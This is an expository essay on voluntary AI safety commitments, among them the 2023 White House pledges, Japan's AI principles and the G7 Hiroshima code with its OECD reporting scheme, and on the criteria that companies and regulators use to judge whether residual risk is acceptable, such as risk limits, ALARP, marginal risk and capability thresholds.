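# Voluntary AI principles that governments ask companies to publish, and how companies judge the risk their safeguards leave

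## What voluntary AI principles and residual risk are

Voluntary AI principles are public promises by companies about how they will build, test and release artificial intelligence. Governments request or endorse these promises, but no law requires companies to make them. Much of the world's AI policy takes this form. Examples given in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) include the commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, the G7's international code of conduct, Canada's code for generative AI and the promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some promises are general statements of intent, while others led companies to publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tests for, the level that triggers action and the action that follows.

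A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. No set of safeguards eliminates the risk, so a company that promises to develop AI safely must decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is small enough. The rule for judging this is a risk acceptance criterion. Under a voluntary promise, the company usually picks the rule and applies it to itself.

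### Three ways a government can ask

In the simplest arrangement, the government writes a list of commitments and companies sign it. The White House did this in 2023 with eight commitments, which sixteen companies eventually signed. Because every signatory makes the same promises, outsiders can compare the companies. The drawback is that some promises don't fit every signatory. Wang and colleagues note that companies that largely do not develop models promised to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

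A government can instead ask each company to write and publish its own rules, as Japan did in 2019. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, but they kept the choice of thresholds for themselves. Rules written this way suit each company's business, but they are hard to compare, and a company can write rules that are easy to keep.

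A legislature can go further and make the company's own document enforceable, which leaves the promise only partly voluntary. Under California's law on safety frameworks, the company still decides most of what its framework contains, but the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. A voluntary code can also exist alongside binding duties. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, a 2025 paper, quotes the European Commission as saying that companies may decline its code for labelling AI-generated content, but that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act still bind them.

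### Why governments ask and companies agree

Governments ask companies for voluntary commitments instead of legislating partly because it is faster. The White House stressed that companies had chosen to take on the 2023 commitments "immediately", and the commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Expertise is another reason governments choose voluntary measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. An official who writes detailed rules with only part of that information may require the wrong safeguard by law, and the technology may have changed by the time the rule applies. Governments also fear slowing an industry they want to keep at home. Voluntary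 measures leave companies free to try different methods, and Wang and colleagues add that such measures can work across countries with different legal systems.

Companies have their own reasons to agree to voluntary principles. According to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a firm known for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and staff. It may also gain influence over later regulations and some protection for its reputation if something goes wrong. Companies also have little to lose by signing. Wang and colleagues observe that a company faces no penalty if it signs and then does nothing, does only part of what it promised, or does it in a way that nobody can check. Even a sincere company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on suppliers and rivals changing too, because a voluntary measure is less likely to change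 a whole market.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems while they are in use, lists reputation, contracts and pressure between the parties as what holds companies to their commitments. It rates self-regulation the weakest of the four arrangements it compares. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical, arguing that companies report on themselves without outside verification and revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face a market incentive to follow.

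*Watermarking Without Standards* adds that voluntary alignment depends on political continuity, but the American record is more mixed. The next administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had legal force, but nobody undid the voluntary commitments. A change of government can still remove the official who had undertaken to remind companies of their commitments.

### Residual risk

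In safety work, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is something that can cause harm. If there is water on a staircase, the water is the hazard, and the risk is how likely someone is to slip and how badly they would be hurt. Specialists call the risk before any safeguards the inherent risk, and the risk that remains after them the residual risk.

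The International Organization for Standardization defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". It adds in a note, reproduced in BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, that this can include risk nobody has identified. An AI company can only calculate the risk its safeguards leave from dangers it has thought of, so the true residual risk may be larger than its figure.

Residual risk also changes over time. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk continuously, treats risk as something that varies with data, computing power and the conditions of use. A company that gives an old model new tools, or offers it to a new group of users, has to judge the residual risk again.

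In the standard procedure, a company estimates the risk, compares it with its criterion for acceptable risk, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and estimates again. The outcome depends on the criterion, which laws do not always supply. The EU's AI Act, which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", but this wording does not specify what makes a risk acceptable.

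### Tests for accepting it

The most direct criterion is a fixed numerical limit on the risk. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Such limits are based on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits.

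A risk limit means little unless we know which harms it covers, over what period and in what territory. The American regulator once set three separate limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict even though the number is more than three times as high. Regulators also disagree about how strict limits should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a yearly British limit of one in a million for transporting dangerous substances and a yearly Swiss limit of one in a hundred billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

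Fixed limits on risk don't account for the cost of meeting them. HSE reports the criticism that they push regulators towards worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", and so towards disproportionate spending. Fixed limits also give a company no reason to reduce risk further once it meets them. In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, already far below the limit for workers, so the limit alone would not have required builders to improve safety.

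British law fills that gap with a test called **"as low as reasonably practicable"** (ALARP), which goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and was excused only if there was a "gross disproportion between them".

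The company is therefore expected to adopt the safeguard unless it can show why it shouldn't, rather than simply weigh costs against benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, told operators to consider what more they could do and why they had not done it. It mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to be ten times the benefits to count as grossly disproportionate. At that ratio, and with the guidance's 2008 value of about £1.65 million for preventing one death, a company facing a risk near the intolerable level would have to spend up to about £16.5 million for each death prevented.

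The practicability test is weak on its own because it sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity passes if nothing more can reasonably be done about it. HSE therefore combines the test with limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, a risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and a risk between the two is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. In mid-2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on the test, but it did not intend to change the principles of this framework. Critics also call the test vague and say that it can stifle innovation.

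*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends the practicability test for advanced AI to avoid a problem with ordinary risk assessment. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite and dominates the calculation. The test may not avoid this problem, because if the risk on one side of Asquith's scale is infinite, no sacrifice on the other side could be disproportionate to it.

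**Conformity with the state of the art.** A company passes this test if it uses the best safety practice available at the time. This is attractive for AI because nobody has to estimate a probability. But the test leaves out cost, so in HSE's example a furniture maker would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory. It also leaves out how much risk remains, and in a young field the best available practice may not be very good.

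British regulators distinguish this test from practicability, though people often confuse the two. HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice, which is a lower standard than using the best controls on the market. It does not automatically require those controls, or hold all employers to a high standard that a few have adopted. When a new technology has little established good practice, HSE advises companies to follow what exists and then look for further measures that would reduce the risk, which it presumes they will take.

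**Marginal risk.** The marginal risk of a company's models is the risk they add to what other available models already pose. Their absolute risk is the risk they pose regardless of other companies' models. Researchers also use "marginal" more broadly, for the difference from any chosen baseline. Williams and colleagues list several baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

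The choice of baseline can determine how risky a model is judged to be. A model may look dangerous compared with the technology of 2023 but harmless compared with last month's releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently say which comparison they were making.

Marginal risk is a useful measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, because a decision-maker wants to know how much worse. Koessler and colleagues generally favour it in those cases, but they insist on expressing it as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The argument for comparing risk with competitors is narrower. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a company's strict safeguards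 on its own model may protect hardly anybody. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the argument holds up in practice. A company rarely knows exactly what a rival's model can do or what protects it. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. People can also combine two models with different strengths to do more damage than they could with either alone. And if every company accepts a small increase in risk over the others, the total gradually rises without anyone having approved it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport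 regulation does use a comparative rule, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

**Weighing risk against benefit.** Companies often also consider whether the good a model does outweighs the harm it might do. This compares the benefits of the whole activity with all the remaining risk, whereas the practicability test compares the cost of one more safeguard with the risk it would remove. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague limit because everything depends on how Google applies it.

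Maritime regulators have tried to put a number on how much benefit should accompany each expected death. They derived it from aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Comparing total benefit with total risk also doesn't show who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, where many of the harms are hard to measure.

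### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's models would have a 4 in 1,000 chance each year of causing some defined catastrophe without safeguards, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The company's safeguards reduce that risk by 90%, to 0.4 in 1,000, which is below the limit.

Now suppose that safeguards available at a reasonable price would stop 97%, cutting the residual risk to 0.12 in 1,000. The company is still under the limit without them, but it could remove 70% of its remaining risk and has chosen not to. Unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, it fails the practicability test. It also falls short of the state of the art.

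A second company has a more dangerous model, with an unmitigated risk of 40 in 1,000. It installs the best safeguards that exist, which cut the risk by 95%, to 2 in 1,000. The company meets the state of the art and passes the practicability test taken alone, but the remaining risk is twice the limit. Getting under the limit would require safeguards that cut the risk by more than 97.5%, and none exist, so a regulator who took the limit seriously would have to tell the company not to release the model.

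| Case (invented numbers) | Residual risk per year | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Practicability | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company stops 90%; nothing better exists | 0.4 in 1,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| First company stops 90%; 97% is available at reasonable cost | 0.4 in 1,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Second company stops 95%; nothing better exists | 2 in 1,000 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

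The marginal test can reverse this result. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards. The second company might estimate that most attackers would use the rival's model anyway, and that its own model, with every safeguard switched off, would add a risk of only 0.5 in 1,000. That added risk is under the limit, even though the model's absolute risk is 40 in 1,000.

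Limits on each company's risk also don't limit the combined risk across companies. Ten companies that each leave a risk of 0.4 in 1,000 a year would all pass, but if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is about 4 in 1,000 a year, the same as for one company with no safeguards.

### Why AI companies use capability thresholds instead

The first company's pass depends on two estimates. If its safeguards stop 70% rather than 90%, the residual risk is 1.2 in 1,000 and the company fails. It also fails if the unmitigated risk was 12 in 1,000 rather than 4. An airline regulator can check such figures against decades of flights, but AI has few past incidents to count, and for some dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant history. Estimates therefore rest on modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable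 for rare and very large harms. The risk is also hard to estimate because researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that when a product's release depends on a risk estimate, the company has an incentive to produce a low one, and the uncertainty in such estimates gives it plenty of room to do so.

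Companies have therefore mostly settled on capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary. A company might say that it will add protections once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Testing a model for that ability is far easier than estimating the yearly chance of an attack. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that each require a specified set of safeguards.

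However, a model's capability is only a stand-in for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster and not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict or too lax. They propose that companies first set a limit on risk, use it to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit in terms of probability and severity. Each had set one implicitly through the safeguards it chose, but most outsiders could not tell what it was.

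A capability threshold determines when a company should add safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes a second threshold in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), for deciding whether a model that has crossed the first is safe to deploy or train further with its safeguards in place. Companies have been vague about how much residual risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework referred to bringing risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the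 same verdict on the same model, but they have no particular reason to agree if the standard is only an "appropriate" level of risk.

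## Japan's request for company principles and the G7 reporting scheme

Japan asked companies to write their own AI rules in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government adopted in March 2019, four years before the White House obtained its list of commitments. Companies helped to draft the request that they would later have to answer. A University of Tokyo professor chaired the council behind it, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories was vice-chair, and the members included people from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data.

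The council addressed most of the document to society at large, especially lawmakers and officials. It named three values (dignity, diversity and sustainability) and seven principles, which cover human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. It chose not to define AI and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general".

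In the two-sentence part for companies, the council wrote that developers and business operators "should establish and comply with the AI development and utilization principles", based on the values and principles above. It then called for a quick international consensus, with countries sharing results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The English leaves it unclear whether "the" principles are one shared set or a separate set for each company. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications resolved this in a later document, where it restated the request as one for companies to set and follow "their own" principles.

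The council asked companies to write principles and comply with them, but it set no deadline or minimum content and named nobody to check compliance. It did not ask companies to publish what they wrote. Under its security principle, the council called for research on assessing and reducing risks, for strong efforts at risk management, including cybersecurity, and for society not to depend on one or a few types of AI. It also wanted society to stay aware of the balance between benefits and risks, but it did not say how much risk would be acceptable.

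### What two companies promised

Fujitsu, a computer and IT services company, announced its AI Commitment in the same month that the government adopted its principles, so it was hardly a response to them. Fujitsu based the commitment on the work of AI4People, a European forum of experts. It promised to provide value to customers and society, to strive for human-centric AI and a sustainable society, to respect people's own decisions, and to emphasise transparency and accountability. An outsider would struggle to show that Fujitsu had broken any of these promises, because a company can strive for something and fail.

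The arrangements Fujitsu built around the commitment are easier to check. Fujitsu's *AI Ethics and Governance* describes a committee of outside experts that evaluates the company's work on AI ethics, and the results of its discussions go to the board. Fujitsu also has an ethical review process and an internal consultation desk. Someone with access to the board's papers could check whether the board received the committee's results, though receiving them does not oblige the board to act on them.

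OKI, which makes cash machines and telecommunications equipment, published its principles in 2019 too. They commit the group to "strive to prevent any unfair discrimination", to consider privacy and to comply with the law. OKI already had to comply with the law, and a company can consider privacy and then decide against it. A testable commitment on discrimination might be that OKI will not sell a system for screening job applicants if its error rates for men and women differ by more than a stated amount. In an account of how it drafted the principles, OKI said that existing laws were not yet fully prepared for AI and that the principles would supplement them, but wording this loose can do little to fill a gap in the law.

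### The business guidelines and the 2025 act

The government has since given companies much more detail about what it expects. In April 2024, two ministries merged three earlier sets of guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover companies that develop AI, provide it or use it in their work. The ministries have revised the guidelines several times, and the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) calls them a "living document". The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026 and is still voluntary. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) explains that the main part covers why companies should act and what they should do, while an appendix covers how.

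Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the act came fully into force that September. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the act has no penalties for those that don't. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. The government can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures".

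Under the act, officials can look into a harmful system, tell the company what they think it should change and inform the public, but they cannot fine the company, order it to withdraw the system or make it keep its own principles. Japan's other laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply to AI and carry their own sanctions. But if a company breaks its AI principles without breaking one of those laws, the government can do little beyond trying to persuade it.

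### Do principles change conduct?

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

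Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that this agreement on words was no reason to expect better conduct. AI ethics had borrowed the form of medical ethics, where principles do influence what doctors do. But doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them legal duties. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into clinical decisions, and bodies that can end their careers. AI developers had none of these to a comparable degree, and they owed their duties largely to employers and shareholders. On this view, agreement on broad principles can hide disagreement about what fairness or privacy requires in a particular product.

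Defenders of voluntary principles reply that they make firmer measures easier to adopt later. A published commitment gives a company's staff a reason to set up a review process, as Fujitsu did, and governments can use its wording in later agreements. Japan's principles came out shortly before the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. The G20 then drew on the OECD's text at a meeting that Japan hosted in June.

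The early principles came first, but that doesn't show that they caused what followed, because governments worried about AI might have written guidelines anyway. In Japan, seven years of this process have led to longer guidance and an act without penalties, so the reply is better as an account of how governments learn to discuss AI than as evidence that companies behave differently.

A company can withdraw a voluntary principle whenever it chooses, even a precise one. In 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that countries were competing globally for AI leadership and that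 democracies should lead in AI. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google didn't need permission from a regulator or anyone else to remove its old pledge. Outsiders noticed because the pledge was clear enough for its removal to mean something, and it was the promise they could most easily hold Google to. OKI, by contrast, could considerably change how it handles privacy without deleting a word of its published principles. Google kept a version of the test that Koessler and colleagues had called very vague, under which it goes ahead where, in its own judgement, the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks.

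### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan took the voluntary approach to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, when it held the presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, leaders told their ministers to begin talks on generative AI. These talks became known as the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of October, the G7 had agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

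The code has 11 actions, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for organisations joining the related reporting scheme. Developers should:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
- find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release;
- publish what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate;
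- share information and report incidents;
- adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
- invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
- help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible;
- give priority to research on safety and on reducing risks to society;
- give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and global health;
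- support international technical standards;
- control the data they put into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Outsiders can easily check some of these actions, such as whether a company has published a description of its model's limits, but hardly any can tell whether it has invested enough in security. Under the code, organisations should not deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The code gives no way to measure whether a risk is substantial, so each company has to set its own criterion for judging the risk that remains after its safeguards.

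### The questions companies answer

The G7 had no way of knowing whether anyone followed the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, its ministers promised to develop a way to monitor the code's use, and they asked the OECD for help. After a pilot that summer, the OECD opened a reporting scheme on 7 February 2025. Any organisation based in an eligible country that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part. Each participant fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers under the participant's name.

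The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. According to the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies had to explain how they test a system before it leaves development, whether they use independent outside experts, how they protect model weights and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. Other questions covered privacy, copyright, watermarks, research spending and work on the UN's development goals.

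Two of the 39 questions come close to the subject of acceptable risk. One is about how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and the other is about how it evaluates a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A company can answer both at length without stating how much risk it is willing to leave. None of the questions requires a risk limit, an estimate of residual risk or the reason a company considered that risk acceptable. If the OECD had asked every developer for its criterion, readers could at least have compared the responses, even if they were all refusals.

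### Who has reported

Twenty organisations reported in the first months, and 25 had done so by the end of 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Japanese companies including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the G7 reporting questionnaire, designed partly for smaller businesses. It replaced some free-text answers with multiple-choice ones and separated the questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, and encouraged them to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis.

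By late November, the OECD list showed 35 reports from 2026, 16 of them from organisations that had also reported in the first round. Fewer than half of the organisations on the published list of pledges had a new report on the site. Those without one included Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and the French model developer Mistral AI. The scheme accepts reports at any time, so none of them had missed a binding deadline. Anthropic and Hitachi reported although they were not on the list of pledges. Two large American developers, Meta and xAI, do not appear in either round.

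| Round | Reports | Organisations reporting for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| First version, February to December 2025 | 25 | 25 |
| Second version, to late November 2026 | 35 | 19 |

Companies can decline to follow the code, and they can also decline to report on whether they follow it. The reports are therefore a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because companies with something embarrassing to disclose are presumably the least likely to take part.

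### What the reports reveal about risk

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises findings from the first 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Many organisations tested their systems by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. Larger companies were piloting watermarks and similar tools, but adoption was limited.

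The OECD's ten main findings contain no figure for the risk that any company accepts and nothing on how developers decide that the added safeguards are enough.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show whether the programmes worked. Most also did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, which makes it hard to use a report as evidence that a company follows the code.

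The questionnaire was partly at fault. Many questions were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", so a company could confirm that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data. The instructions also left organisations unsure what to report on. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. A customer comparing two suppliers might find that their reports covered different things.

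The companies with the most dangerous models did not submit the longest reports. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, Anthropic's at 10, and that of a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees at 9. They noticed that some leading developers, which could have given the most detail, instead referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered the question about unreasonable risks by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website. It answered most of the other questions in the same way. The hub does contain substantive information, such as an explanation that models reaching certain capability thresholds will get additional safeguards. But Anthropic can edit its website at any time, and it has. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments*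 page now describes a framework the company uses to comply with a California law passed in September 2025, five months after the report. Someone who follows the report's references today will not find the text Anthropic was referring to.

One advantage of the scheme is that the OECD keeps each report under a fixed date, whereas Google could replace the principles on its own website. Readers should therefore be able to see what a company has changed from one year to the next, but only if the company put its answers in the report. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere.

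They also suggest more pointed questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations and what the board oversees. Good answers would show outsiders who accepts the residual risk, but none of the suggested questions covers how much risk that person may accept.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD says on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publication, and that the submitting organisation alone is responsible for their accuracy. Participating organisations can receive recognition under the scheme's brand, but the OECD warns that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. In the scheme's first version, organisations confirmed that their information was accurate to the best of their knowledge, but the OECD announced no penalty for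 a false answer.

The OECD analyses the reports as a group, which shows what companies claim to do but cannot reveal that a particular company has described a test it never ran. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. Readers could then tell which claims had been checked, although companies would still choose what to have audited.

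The scheme has no verification or penalties, so it has to rely mainly on reputation. That works only if customers and investors can tell good practice from bad. Ranking the reports would be an obvious way to help them, but the OECD reports that participants "strongly object" to any ranking because it could punish honest companies and discourage others from joining. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits to a failed safety test would look worse than one that reports nothing. But it also protects companies with weak practices, and Bogen and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to support comparisons that would expose their gaps.

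Few people were paying close attention to the scheme. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, where awareness is probably higher than average, and about half knew of the scheme but not in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire submitted a report.

The best evidence for the scheme comes from several participants, who told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This supports the argument that voluntary principles prepare internal processes, though these organisations chose to take part and were describing themselves. Taking part may also require little effort. In the instructions for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD estimated that the questionnaire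 would take an organisation three to four hours.

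## The White House commitments of 2023 and how well companies kept them

In 2023 the White House drew up a list of promises on AI safety and persuaded leading companies to sign it. Seven signed on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had joined them. Elon Musk's company xAI never publicly signed, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

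The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text, limited any commitment about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", meaning models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a model only as powerful as GPT-4 had not promised to test it or report on it. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead set the threshold at the company's own most advanced model. This suited companies that might never lead the industry, but it still excluded their smaller and cheaper models, however many people used them.

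### The eight commitments

The two versions are otherwise almost identical. Companies promised to:

1. Red-team their major new models, using both staff and independent experts. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and harms such as bias. An outsider knows only what the company reports about these tests, and can't easily judge how hard the testers tried.
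2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, by setting up or joining a forum. Anyone can see who belongs to a forum, but usually not what the members tell each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights by restricting staff access, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely. An outsider can't check any of this, and might learn of a failure only after a theft.
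4. Reward people who report flaws, through bounties or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme. This is fairly easy to check, because a company usually has to publicise a bounty to attract anyone.
5. Develop watermarks or similar means of identifying AI-generated audio and images, along with tools to detect them. An outsider can test a company's output. However, the promise covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, and there is no deadline for doing so.
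6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable uses, safety tests and effects on society. This is the easiest promise to check, although a company may withhold results that it considers irresponsible to disclose.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and threats to privacy. An outsider can find the published research but can't say how much of it amounts to a priority.
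8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI. Almost any large technology company could point to something that fits.

Even the easier promises have gaps. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House spoke broadly of helping users recognise AI-generated content, but the detailed wording of the fifth commitment left out text. A company could therefore keep that commitment fully and do nothing about automated written propaganda.

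### Testing without a standard for release

The White House introduced the July list by saying that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them. In the list, companies promised only to test their products and report on them. They did not agree on an acceptable level of residual risk, a capability threshold or any test result that would stop a release.

If a company's red team found that a new model gave a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company could describe the tests in its public report, release the model unchanged and still keep its promises on testing and reporting. As Ee and O'Brien pointed out, the companies did not promise that senior staff would see the red team's results before deciding whether to release a model. Nor did they promise that outside experts would test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one.

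The companies were just as free to decide whether to let the public download a model. They agreed that it was vital to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Meta, which had released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and modify, could accept that wording as easily as companies that kept their weights private.

The second commitment comes closest to a risk acceptance criterion. In it, companies promised to join a forum through which they could develop and adopt shared standards and best practices. A promise to meet those standards before each release would have been a version of the state-of-the-art test. But a company could keep its promise by joining the forum, which had yet to develop many of the standards.

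### After the change of administration

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody specified whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they covered the same issues, so a company could argue that a state or foreign law had already released it.

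In October 2023, President Biden also issued an executive order that required leading companies to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported, but the voluntary promises stayed in place.

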